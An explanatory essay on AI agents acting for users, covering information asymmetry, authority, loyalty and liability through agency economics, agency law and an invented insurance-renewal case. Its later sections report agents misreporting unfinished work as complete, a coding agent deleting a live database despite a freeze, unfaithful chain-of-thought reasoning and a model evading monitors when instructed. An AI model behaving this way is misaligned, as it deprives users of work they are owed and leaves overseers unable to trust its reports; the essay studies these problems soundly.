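# AI agents acting for users: information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and liability

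## What it means for an AI agent to act for a user

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task through tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, with little human involvement. In 2026 people use AI agents to book appointments, buy presents, return clothes and renew insurance. The user states a goal, the agent does the work out of sight, and the user gets a short message with the result.

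People have long delegated work and seen only the result, as clients do with brokers and owners do with managers. Economists and lawyers have long studied the problems this can cause. The person doing the work usually knows more about it than the person who asked for it, has to make decisions the instructions didn't cover, and may have other interests. AI agents raise these problems in a different form, because a program provided by one or more companies now does the work.

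### From goal to report

An AI agent is built around a language model, the kind of program that also powers chatbots. On its own, a language model only produces text. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) groups what developers add to it into planning, memory and tool use. For planning, the model breaks a large task into smaller ones, often by writing out the steps before taking any. Memory is a store outside the model for information the task will need later. Tools are connections to websites and other programs. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that ordinary software executes, such as an instruction to run a search, open a page or make a payment. The software then returns the result to the model as text, which the model uses to produce the next step.

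The cycle runs until the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call. This message, the report, is generated text like the rest of the model's output. Nothing in the mechanism forces it to list every step, and a complete list would often be too long to read.

Google's assistant Gemini, which now has a switch between "Chat" and "Task", is a current example. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) relays a case from Google's own announcement. A Google vice president wanted his family's Honda serviced early on a Friday and told Gemini to call the two dealerships closest to him. Gemini looked them up on Google Maps, phoned both at the same time, waited on hold, made the appointment and entered it in his calendar, all in less than five minutes. Its tools were the map, the phone line and the calendar. Google chose this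 case to promote its product, so it shows what Gemini can do when things go well but not how often it succeeds.

An AI agent can carry out tasks that a chatbot can only explain. If a user wants to return a sweater, ordinary Gemini can find the order email and explain the shop's return policy. In the hands-on test in TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free*, the Task version also went to the retailer's website, filled in the return form and asked whether to submit it. A chatbot's mistake does damage once somebody acts on it, and that person has a chance to notice it first. An AI agent may have already made a mistaken booking or payment by the time anyone reads about it. Kolt gives the example of an online phishing campaign, which an AI agent can run, not just explain how to run.

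AI agents that act for users are a recent development. AutoGPT, an early and not very reliable agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, could already create subagents, which are other agents that take over part of the task. OpenAI released its first AI agent, Operator, in January 2025. Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, had passed 10 million downloads by the end of November, according to the Reuters article *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026). Use is still uneven. The same article cites one industry report that 8 percent of US shoppers use AI agents for purchases and another that 39 percent of shoppers in China have done so, though the reports come from different companies and the comparison is loose.

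Reuters also tested Muse by giving it a $200 budget to buy presents for five fictional relatives. When the testers asked for athletic shoes, Muse set a $60 limit and suggested only Skechers. Nike and Adidas sell plenty of shoes under $60, but Muse offered them only after the testers raised the shoe budget. Three attempts to buy a skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta failed, and Muse made a purchase from Sephora instead. One shopping trip cannot show how common such results are. Still, a user who saw only the shortlist and did not know what shoes cost would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

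Companies build in checks. According to Eastern Eye's *Meta is bringing its AI shopping assistant Muse to the UK*, Muse cannot complete a purchase or send an email without the user's approval, and a separate security system compares its actions with the permissions the user has granted. Gemini lets the user set a hard spending cap and supplies receipts. These checks cover the moment of payment, the amount, and the accounts the AI agent may access, but they do much less to control how the list of options is compiled.

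### Who is involved

The user is the person who gives the task, the deployer is the company that offers the AI agent to users, and the developer is the company that makes the underlying model. Meta is both deployer and developer of Muse, since it offers the product and a Meta laboratory built the model. The deployer and developer are different when one company builds an AI agent on another company's model. OpenAI's Agents API, a service for outside builders, makes that easier. Shivam's *AI in 2026* lists it among the year's launches. An insurance comparison site could use such a service to build an AI agent. The site would write the agent's standing instructions, choose its tools and make deals with insurers. The developer would have shaped the model's general behaviour in training, and might know nothing about the deals.

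Everyone else whom the AI agent deals with or affects is a third party. In the Honda example, these are the dealerships, whose staff learned at the start of the call that they were talking to an AI. Some third parties refuse to deal with outside AI agents. Amazon, for example, blocks them from scanning its website. Other third parties are the deployer's business partners. Retailers that partner with Muse work with it to build "connectors", software that lets Muse buy from them. Connectors are meant to make partners easier to buy from than other shops, though this does not always work, since Ulta was a partner too. A deployer's commercial arrangements can therefore skew what a user is offered, even if nobody intends it.

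The principal is the party an agent acts for. With a consumer product, that is normally the user.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists use "agent" for almost anything that acts, and the term "AI agent" comes from that usage. Economists and lawyers each give the word a narrower meaning, and their two meanings differ.

The standard economic definition comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. For them an agency relationship is a contract under which one or more people engage another person to do something for them, and leave some of the decisions to that person. If both sides look after their own welfare, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on keeping the agent in line. The agent can spend money on reassuring the principal. It is generally impossible to close the gap for free, and so the relationship has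 a price:

agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

The principal bears the monitoring costs. Jensen and Meckling include budget limits and operating rules in monitoring, as well as observation, so a spending cap on an AI agent is monitoring in their sense. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that it will pay compensation if it does. The residual loss is the monetary value of the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best.

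In a made-up example, a client spends an hour, worth $30 to her, checking a human broker's quotes, and the broker spends $10 per client on a guarantee. The policy he picks is still worth $50 less to her than the best one on the market, so the agency costs total $90. If finding the better policy would take her another two hours, worth $60, she is better off accepting the $50 loss. Jensen and Meckling define the residual loss on the assumption that both sides have already monitored and bonded as much as is worthwhile, so some loss remains even in a well-run relationship.

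Economists apply the idea of agency to almost anyone whose actions affect a person who has delegated something to them. Jensen and Meckling find agency costs in any cooperative effort, including the writing of their own paper. The theory needs some care when applied to software, because economists assume the agent has its own welfare to look after, and Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. The deployer, however, is a company that earns revenue from the user or someone else, and the user has in effect delegated the task to it as well. Much of what economists would predict about a self-interested agent therefore fits the deployer better than the program.

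In law, agency is a relationship that two parties create by agreement. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines it in section 1.01. The principal shows a wish that the agent act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees. Kleinberger (2011) points out in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* that the agreement can be informal or merely implied. The Restatement also defines the relationship as fiduciary, which means the law binds the agent to act with loyalty and care for the principal, who depends on them.

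In this definition, control is a right that the principal need not exercise all the time. According to DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, it includes the power to give the agent new instructions along the way and to end the agent's authority, even where doing so breaks a contract. The agent gains the power to affect the principal's legal relations, for instance by making a contract that binds the principal (DeMott and Tan, 2025). The economists' definition does not mention this power. Because the power can have large consequences, courts take the requirements for agency seriously. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a successful California ballot measure wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials had declined to. The US Supreme Court held that the sponsors were not the state's agents, since they owed California no fiduciary duties and were not under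 its control.

Economists and lawyers use the word "agency" differently even when describing a business corporation. Jensen and Meckling treat the relationship between stockholders and a company's manager as a pure agency relationship. Kolt notes that, under the Restatement, shareholders and directors are not in a true agency relationship. An AI agent may likewise cause every problem that economists associate with agents without being an agent in the legal sense, because the legal definition requires a person and a program is not one.

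### Dana's insurance

An invented case makes the difficulties easier to hold on to. Dana tells an AI agent to renew her home insurance for under $1,200. It reports: "Done, $1,140." Dana does not know that the AI agent

- compared only two insurers;
- stated that the house had no history of water damage;
- chose the insurer that pays the deployer a commission;
- let a subagent fill in the form;
- accepted a policy that excludes floods.

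A flood then causes $10,000 of damage, and the insurer refuses the claim.

The case is close to what companies already sell. NDTV Profit's *Meta launches Muse In UK* reports that Meta promotes Muse in Britain for car insurance renewals, among other chores. The report Dana received is accurate but incomplete. She has a policy, and its price is $60 below her limit. An approval step like Muse's would have let her look before paying, but whether she would have noticed the flood exclusion depends on what the deployer chose to show on the screen.

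Dana's instruction also has a common flaw. She gave a price but didn't say what the policy should cover, presumably because she thought that was obvious. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that when people leave something they care about out of an AI system's objective, the system often pushes that thing to an extreme.

The case raises at least these questions:

- What could Dana have found out about the work, and would a fuller report or a record of the steps have helped her?
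- Can the AI agent be her agent in the legal sense, or is it only a tool?
- Did an instruction to renew for under $1,200 allow it to accept the exclusion, to make statements about the house, or to pass the form to a subagent?
- Do the policy and the statement about water damage bind Dana towards the insurer, although she saw neither?
- Whose interests did the choice of insurer serve, and would the commission matter if that insurer was also the cheaper of the two?
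- Does the deployer owe Dana the loyalty that she could expect from a human agent?
- Is Dana to blame in any way for things that she did not know were happening?
- Who should bear the $10,000, and who would bear it under the law and the contracts of today?

### Where the analysis comes from

Legal scholars were writing about such programs long before the programs could do tasks like renewing an insurance policy. Lawrence Solum's "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992), which Kolt calls the seminal article, examined whether an AI system could be a legal person. Several later articles examined the narrower commercial question of whether a computer or an "electronic agent" could enter into a binding contract. Kolt considers Samir Chopra and Laurence White's book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) the most comprehensive treatment. Some of the older writing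 compared these programs to a calculator or a fax machine, which is a poor comparison for software that works out its own steps.

Kolt uses economics to explain how delegation to AI agents built on language models goes wrong, and draws on agency law for principles to deal with it. Kolt uses agency law to understand the problems and does not argue that courts would apply it directly to an AI agent. The analysis focuses on three problems. The first is information asymmetry, which means that the agent, or the company behind it, has information about the work that the principal lacks. The second is authority, which concerns how much discretion the agent has when its instructions are incomplete, as they nearly always are. The third is loyalty, which concerns whether the agent acts in the principal's interests or in someone else's. Kolt adds delegation to subagents as a fourth problem, though it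 mostly raises the first three again, one step further from the user. Information asymmetry also affects authority and loyalty, because a principal who cannot see what the agent did has no good way of telling whether it kept to its instructions or whom it favoured.

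## Information asymmetry: what the user cannot see

When the report arrived, Dana knew that she had a policy and that it cost $1,140. The AI agent had handled much more information, and the deployer knew about a commission that Dana was never shown. Economists classify such information gaps by when they arise. Some facts are already hidden when the principal chooses an agent, and others arise later, while the agent works unobserved.

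### Hidden quality and hidden action

Hidden quality is a fact about the agent or the company behind it that the principal cannot discover before handing over the task. It leads to adverse selection, in which bad offers drive out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, with used cars as the example. The owner of a car knows whether it is a bad one (a "lemon") but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

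In Akerlof's numerical example, with the units changed to dollars, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth $1,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars won't sell either, and the average value falls again. The same happens at any price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

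Something similar could happen with AI agents. An agent that collects ten insurance quotes costs more to run than one that collects two. If users can't tell them apart, the deployer of the more thorough agent can't charge more for it and earns less. But this argument applies only when the seller knows more than the buyer. Akerlof also shows that trade continues when both sides share the same estimate of quality. A deployer with a new product may have little idea how well it handles home insurance, in which case the user faces a risk but no information asymmetry.

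Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that counter hidden quality. A brand name helps because a disappointed customer can stop buying. That works well for hamburgers, but Dana may not find out that she was poorly served until there is a flood. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies agency theory to organisations that adopt AI models, adds screening, where the principal works to learn about the agent before relying on it. A company can test an AI model before adopting it, but a person with one policy to renew will rarely do so.

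Hidden action is what the agent does, unobserved, after the principal has delegated the task. It creates moral hazard, because someone whose conduct nobody can observe has less reason to take care. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote about moral hazard in medical insurance in the 1960s.

In Dana's case, the commission arrangement is a hidden quality because it existed before she typed her instruction. The other four facts are hidden actions: comparing only two insurers, making the statement about water damage, using a subagent and accepting the flood exclusion. The boundary between the two categories depends partly on how often something happens. If this AI agent always stops after two insurers, that habit was already a hidden quality when Dana chose the agent. The insurer also lacked information, since it couldn't see the house and relied on the statement about water damage.

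Moral hazard requires someone with a reason to limit effort. A program does not get tired, but computation costs money, and someone decides how much to use. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an AI agent that chooses which language model to run and how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) to use on the task, without the user seeing either choice. Each extra token improves the result less than the one before. If the AI agent is paid by the amount of computation, its incentives diverge from the user's. The paper analyses a contract that instead pays the agent a share of the output's value, and finds a threshold share at which the agent's best choice switches from one language model to another. Payment can therefore affect a choice that the user never sees. This is a theoretical result, and Dana has no such contract.

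A bad hidden action can result from incompetence as well as moral hazard. Kolt argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence, whereas with human agents it is motivation. An AI agent may have compared only two insurers because the deployer was saving money, or because it failed to load the other insurers' websites. The user would see the same report either way, but paying for results would help only in the first case.

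### Which information is worth having

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which clues are worth using when a principal cannot see the agent's work. In his model, the agent chooses how hard to work and dislikes effort. The principal sees only the outcome, which depends on both effort and luck. Since she can't pay for effort directly, she has to make pay depend on the outcome, which exposes the agent to bad luck. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. In a numerical version, he puts in half as much effort as he would if the owner could observe it.

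Now let the principal also see a further signal, y. Holmstrom proved that y is worth using only if it says something about the agent's action that the outcome does not. It is worthless when

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Here f is the probability of seeing x and y together when the agent's effort is a. Effort appears only in h, whose other argument is x, so once the principal knows the outcome x, she learns nothing more about effort from y.

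For the repairman, a useful signal is which part of the machine broke. For the same running time, the best contract pays him more if the failure was in a part he had no control over than if it was in a part he looks after. For Dana, a useful signal would be the number of insurers the AI agent contacted, because the agent could have reached the price of $1,140 by luck after two quotes or by hard work after fifteen. A second email confirming the price would give Dana no information about the search.

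Even an imprecise signal can help. Holmstrom concludes that very casual supervision can benefit both sides. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) reports that economists regard this as perhaps the most robust result on moral hazard, and extends it to cases where Holmstrom's mathematical shortcut may fail.

The result has two limits here. First, it shows that a free informative signal has some value, but not how much. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, point out that the benefit is hard to compare with the cost, because economists usually cannot solve for the best contract and see how it changes with better information. Second, Holmstrom's principal uses the signal to adjust the agent's pay, which Dana can't do. Knowing that the AI agent contacted two insurers helps her only if she can still reject the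 policy, order another search or switch to a different deployer next year.

### Four reasons for not knowing

"Dana didn't know" can describe quite different situations. The table fills in some details that her case leaves open.

| Why Dana does not know | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| She did not look | The flood exclusion is in the policy document in her inbox | Reading it, or a report that puts the exclusion beside the price |
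| No record exists | Nothing shows what the subagent did before it filled in the form | An action log, switched on before the task starts |
| She cannot judge the record | The log lists two insurers, but she has no idea whether two is few | Someone who knows the market, or a standard to compare with |
| The company keeps it secret | The deployer's commission agreement | A duty to disclose it |

A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for another. A longer log won't help a user who couldn't interpret the shorter one or didn't read it. A duty to disclose a fact doesn't help if nobody recorded it. Only some of the missing information can be recovered later. Dana can still read the policy document after the flood, but if nobody logged the subagent's steps, a court order can't recover them.

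Kolt describes current AI agents as black boxes in two senses, which correspond to the last two rows. They are technical black boxes because researchers are still at an early stage in explaining how language models work internally, so even an expert with full access to the record can't properly interpret it. They are also institutional black boxes because outsiders get little information about the design and safety testing of leading models, and no access to the training data of the best models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. A company could disclose this information immediately if it wanted to.

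### When a check is worth its cost

Of the four, not looking seems the easiest to fix, and the easiest to blame on the user. But looking takes time. Let p be the chance that the AI agent has made a serious error, L the loss if it has, and d the share of such errors that a check would catch while Dana can still put them right. A check that costs c is worth making if

d × p × L > c

Suppose 2 percent of renewals contain a serious error, the error costs $10,000, and reading the policy catches 40 percent of such errors. A check then saves an average of 0.4 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $80. If Dana values her time at $30 an hour, a two-hour check costs $60 and leaves her $20 better off on average, but a six-hour check costs $180 and leaves her $100 worse off. In the second case it is rational not to check, even though she will regret it if the flood comes. Whether that also excuses her morally is a separate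 question.

These figures are invented and the formula is crude. It assumes that correcting an error costs nothing once Dana has found it. It also treats a 2 percent chance of losing $10,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $200. People who buy insurance usually consider the risk worse, so a check is probably worth somewhat more to Dana than $80.

Checking tends to be less worthwhile for harder tasks, even though they go wrong more often. Suppose Dana has to insure a small factory. The chance of error doubles to 4 percent, but she understands so little of the policy that she would catch only 10 percent of errors. The check now saves $40, half as much as before, and it takes longer. But if the possible loss were $100,000, the same check would save $400 and might well be worth making.

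Kolt notes that agency costs typically rise with the complexity of the task, including when the principal could not have done it herself. He quotes Arrow, who explains that the principal can never hope to check the work completely because "the agent has been selected for his specialized knowledge". Drawing on the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, Kolt adds that AI agents pose a further problem because people are supposed to monitor systems meant to outperform people. Checking everything would also take the user nearly as much work as doing the task herself.

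Dana also doesn't know p, the error rate used in the calculation, which is itself a hidden quality. She sees one renewal a year, while the deployer may see thousands. The deployer can also spread the cost of a check. With 100,000 users like Dana, a test programme that caught 40 percent of the errors would prevent an average of $8 million in losses a year. If it cost $1 million, that would be $10 per user, far less than the $60 or $180 each would spend alone. This is a good reason for the deployer to do much of the checking, though it does not settle who should pay for the errors that get through.

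Checks don't have to cover every task. Holmstrom discusses investigating only when the outcome is bad, and investigating at random. If the penalties can be high enough, even a very small chance of inspection will deter the agent from misbehaving. An investigation after the flood would come too late for Dana, although it might make the deployer more careful next time. Random checks could work earlier. But a penalty only works if it falls on someone who minds it. A fine won't change the behavior of a program that isn't built to take money into account, so the company has to pay it.

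### The duty to inform

A client who hires a human broker can rely on the broker's legal duties to inform her, as well as on her own checking. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, the summary of American agency law, an agent must make a "reasonable effort to provide the principal with facts". According to Kolt, this covers facts that the agent knows or should know, if he knows that the principal would want them or if they are material to his duties. Section 8.12 adds a duty to keep and render accounts. Kolt also lists a duty to disclose the agent's own breaches and a general duty of honesty. In a dispute, the agent must show that he disclosed enough.

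These duties would have made a large difference to Dana. A human broker acting as her agent would have had to tell her about the flood exclusion, because almost any homeowner would want to know about it, and about the commission, because it might have influenced his choice. An account, by contrast, would mostly have shown where the $1,140 went, which she already knew. The duty to inform also makes economic sense, because the broker already has the fact and can pass it on in a sentence, whereas Dana might need hours to find it.

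Kolt uses these duties as a guide for AI agents, but it is hard to say what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". For example, the insurer's website probably returned the full policy text to the model. One might say that the agent knew about the flood exclusion because those words were in its input. Or one might require that the model could have answered correctly if Dana had asked about floods, or that the exclusion affected its choice. These tests can give different answers. Kolt calls it an open scientific question how to uncover what a model "knows" and whether it communicates this accurately.

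Kolt considers the older comparison of AI systems to calculators out of date, because AI systems can already mislead people, withhold information strategically and flatter users by agreeing with them. A calculator can be neither honest nor dishonest, so it does not raise this problem.

A "should know" standard seems easier to apply than a "knows" standard, because a court can decide what a competent broker would have noticed in a home insurance policy without looking inside a model. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who propose using objective standards like this to impose liability when AI agents lack intentions. Their proposal concerns liability, but the same approach could work for disclosure. A rule might require any report on an insurance purchase to state the main exclusions, whatever the model "knew". The commission is an even easier case, because the deployer's staff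 know about it in the ordinary sense. Whose knowledge counts when the insurer relies on a false statement is a separate question for contract law.

### Do AI agents make the asymmetry worse?

Kolt claims that AI agents make the familiar problems of monitoring worse. They can work at a speed and scale that no human supervisor can match, may take on tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, and sometimes act unpredictably. But he also observes that they can be more transparent than human agents. Developers can make them automatically record their activities in detail. Developers also know an agent's architecture and training data, while employers have no comparable knowledge of their employees. They can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts, and run experiments on it that nobody could run on a person.

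Both claims can be true, because they concern different people. A human broker who phones two insurers and gives up may leave no record, whereas the deployer of an AI agent that does the same can have every call and page on file. The deployer can therefore know more about the agent's work than an employer usually knows about an employee's. But Dana, who gets a two-word message, knows no more than she would have learned from a lazy broker. Recording everything may even widen the gap between what she knows and what the deployer knows, unless she, or someone working for her, can obtain and understand the records.

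*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents that delegate to one another, addresses the objection that better technology will make such systems fully observable. It argues that seeing an AI agent's internal states would not reliably reveal its intent. It adds that monitoring is so costly that asymmetry is likely to persist anyway, and that without monitoring costs there would be little reason to delegate. The point about cost is strong, and the checking calculation supports the same conclusion. But the last claim goes too far, since Dana might want to delegate her renewal even if monitoring were free, just to avoid filling in the form.

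Kolt's claim holds for users, on present evidence, but is doubtful for deployers. Automatic recording removes one of the four reasons for not knowing, the missing record, but does little about the other three. Experiments can test how much users learn from logs and reasoning text.

### Where the principal-agent model stops fitting

The analysis so far treats Dana as a principal who cannot fully observe her agent. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, argue that AI agents seem to fit this model well but depart from it in several ways.

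In the standard model, the principal designs the arrangement. But most users of AI agents neither program nor deploy them, and can adjust a commercial product only in simple ways, such as by rewording the instruction. A user with technical skill and money can build or customise an AI agent. Other users take what the deployer offers, and the AI agent may then influence them more than they influence it. Dana, for example, accepted terms of service rather than writing a contract with incentives in it.

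There may also be what Stocker and Lehr call "shadow principals": developers, platforms or advertisers whose aims shape the AI agent's behaviour without the user's knowledge. The user then wrongly believes that they alone control the agent. Such a user knows less than the principal in Holmstrom's model, who cannot see the agent's effort but understands its incentives, and so can work out what a rational agent will do and design the pay accordingly. Dana does not know that there is a commission to allow for, so she has no reason to take precautions.

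Economists could deal with some of this using existing theory, which already covers agents who serve several principals with different interests. A harder problem is that users shape an AI agent that adapts to them, and over time it also shapes their preferences. Agency costs only make sense as a measure if the principal's goals stay the same. Suppose Dana's AI agent presents every insurance renewal as a matter of price, and after some years she thinks of insurance that way too. The gap between her goals and the agent's conduct has closed, but she is no better protected against floods.

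Stocker and Lehr make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often any of this happens. They call for ways to measure it, since users cannot complain about misalignment they cannot detect. They also note that the better an AI agent serves its user, the more she trusts it, and the more exposed she is if it starts acting against her interests. After five good renewals, Dana will probably put the chance of error well below 2 percent and stop checking, even if the deployer signed a new commission agreement last month.

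## How far reports, logs and monitoring inform the user

If Dana stops checking after a few good renewals, she depends on the information she can get with little effort. The AI agent sends her a closing report. She might also be able to read its chain of thought or its action log, a record of the steps it took. Or she could have a second system monitor the agent. Most of the evidence on these sources comes from AI agents that write software, because their work leaves detailed records that researchers can compare with the agents' reports. The percentages may differ for an agent that buys insurance.

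### The agent's own report

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents admit to unfinished work. The researchers gave twelve models long but feasible jobs, such as reviewing a billing service's code for security problems, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped the review. All the files fitted into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The researchers then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that occurred only in that file.

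In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent, and disclosed it in only about a fifth. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, stronger models did not report incomplete work more truthfully than weaker ones.

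The misleading reports hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8 percent, but anyone reading their reports would have known to look further.

These tasks were demanding, and the researchers warn against applying the rates to all work. They used large collections of files partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Reports on everyday work seem to be better, though still often unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from a public collection of real coding sessions, described in *SWE-chat* (2026). It found that 37 percent of the reports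 contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support.

In a study of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. The agent had often done some real work. In one case it submitted a repair to a live service and then reported the service "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

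Studies based on users' complaints give lower figures, because they measure the share of complaints that involve false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.6 percent of these episodes, and its share grew over time even as the episodes became rarer overall. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users describe, and puts misreported actions at 10.3 percent. One user found that the agent had reported updating 15 files but had missed one. Neither figure includes false reports that nobody noticed, which matter most for someone like Dana.

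*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations in which AI agents changed flights, handled returns or fixed phone problems. The agents completed 82 percent of the tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, 45 and 47 percent of the failures, respectively, ended with the agent announcing success. In one case, the agent confirmed a $686 refund that was not in the database. In the telecom tasks, only 3 percent of failures ended this way. The simulated customer could check the result independently in those tasks, which may have made the agents' claims more accurate. Advani is cautious about this explanation because only one of the three kinds of task allowed such checks.

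Dana can similarly confirm that the policy exists without relying on the agent, because the policy document comes from the insurer. But nothing the insurer sends her will show how many other insurers the agent contacted.

A false report can do further damage when the user relies on it to decide what to do next. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

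Smyth and colleagues suggest that training is the cause, but they have not tested this. If graders reward work that looks finished, a model can earn the reward by doing the work or by claiming to have done it. On a short task the two take about the same effort, but on a long, tedious one, claiming takes much less. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its older model o3, and began rewarding models during training for honestly admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs.

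The report Dana's agent gave her would pass most of these tests. *MCAIR* (2026) counts a report as unfaithful if it indicates success when the agent did not complete the task as required. Dana's agent did renew her insurance for under $1,200, and it never claimed to have searched the whole market. Its report was true but left out what she would have wanted to know, and studies of false claims do not measure how common such omissions are.

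### The chain of thought

Dana could read the chain of thought to learn why the AI agent chose this insurer, which a list of actions can't show. That only works if the text mentions what actually influenced the choice.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they assumed the hint had influenced it and checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 percent. Both models are old by now, but the experiment closely resembles Dana's case. If the deployer's standing instructions favour a partner insurer, the model might pick that insurer and write only about its price.

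The chain of thought is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. Dana learns something important if she finds a preferred partner mentioned there, but she can't conclude from the lack of a mention that the partnership played no role.

An agent's written reasoning can also be wrong about the result. In Advani's customer-service data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning at length, had the highest rate of false success. It reported success in 79 percent of the tasks it failed, and its reasoning tended to contain justifications for that conclusion rather than checks of it.

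Developers rely on the chain of thought more than users do, mainly to detect misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that misbehaviour is harder to detect from the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than from that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's safety documentation, which The Stack quotes, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded.

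OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is reassuring if the monitors judged only the models' actions, but if they also relied on reasoning text, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less in that text.

Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more processing without expressing it in text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less concerned about Astra than about competitors who might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

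Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would be hard for Dana to use. Kolt cites a warning that agents now produce thousands of words of reasoning for a single action, more than a user can keep up with.

### The action log

The software that carries out an agent's tool calls can record each call and its result, so an action log doesn't depend on the model's description of its own work. Smyth and colleagues counted the files an agent had opened from such records, without asking any model for a judgment. A log of Dana's renewal would show which insurers' websites the AI agent visited, what it entered about water damage, and that it passed the form to a subagent.

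Dana would learn less from the log about what the agent took from the pages it opened. In the file-review experiment, the agent read less than half of the lines in 17.8 percent of the runs that covered every file. Even when all the evidence for a planted defect had reached the model, the agent failed to report the defect about one time in six. Dana's log might show that the full policy text, including the flood exclusion, had reached the model, but she still wouldn't know whether the exclusion had affected the choice.

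Reading a log correctly can also take expertise. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". A developer skimming the log would have seen only successes, and the agent corrected the mistake only after the user questioned the report. Even the researchers could not settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records did not show what state the work had been in.

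Subagents complicate the record further. Different products store subagent activity in different ways, and Smyth and colleagues had to gather it from separate files before they could measure anything. In another experiment, they required some agents to use subagents and prohibited others from using them. Agents with subagents covered more files, but when their reviews were incomplete, 83 to 100 percent of the reports, depending on the model, still did not disclose this. Dana's agent could similarly pass on a subagent's mistake without noticing it.

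Sorting out a disputed claim also takes time. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, it took an average of four further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of work by the agent, not counting the user's reading and typing time. Half of the cases took less than six minutes of agent time, so some very long ones raised the average. These users were mostly software developers who had already noticed that something was wrong, whereas Dana would have to find the problem first.

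### A second system that checks the first

Software can read a long log more easily than Dana can, and another language model is the obvious choice. Advani asked five models whether the agent in a customer-service conversation had completed its task. One way to score such a judge is to measure how often it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 50 percent. No judge scored above 65 percent under any of the instructions Advani tried, even with the full specification of the task. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of success, but such language is also common in false reports. A simple statistical program, trained on the words that occur in true and false successes, scored 83 percent.

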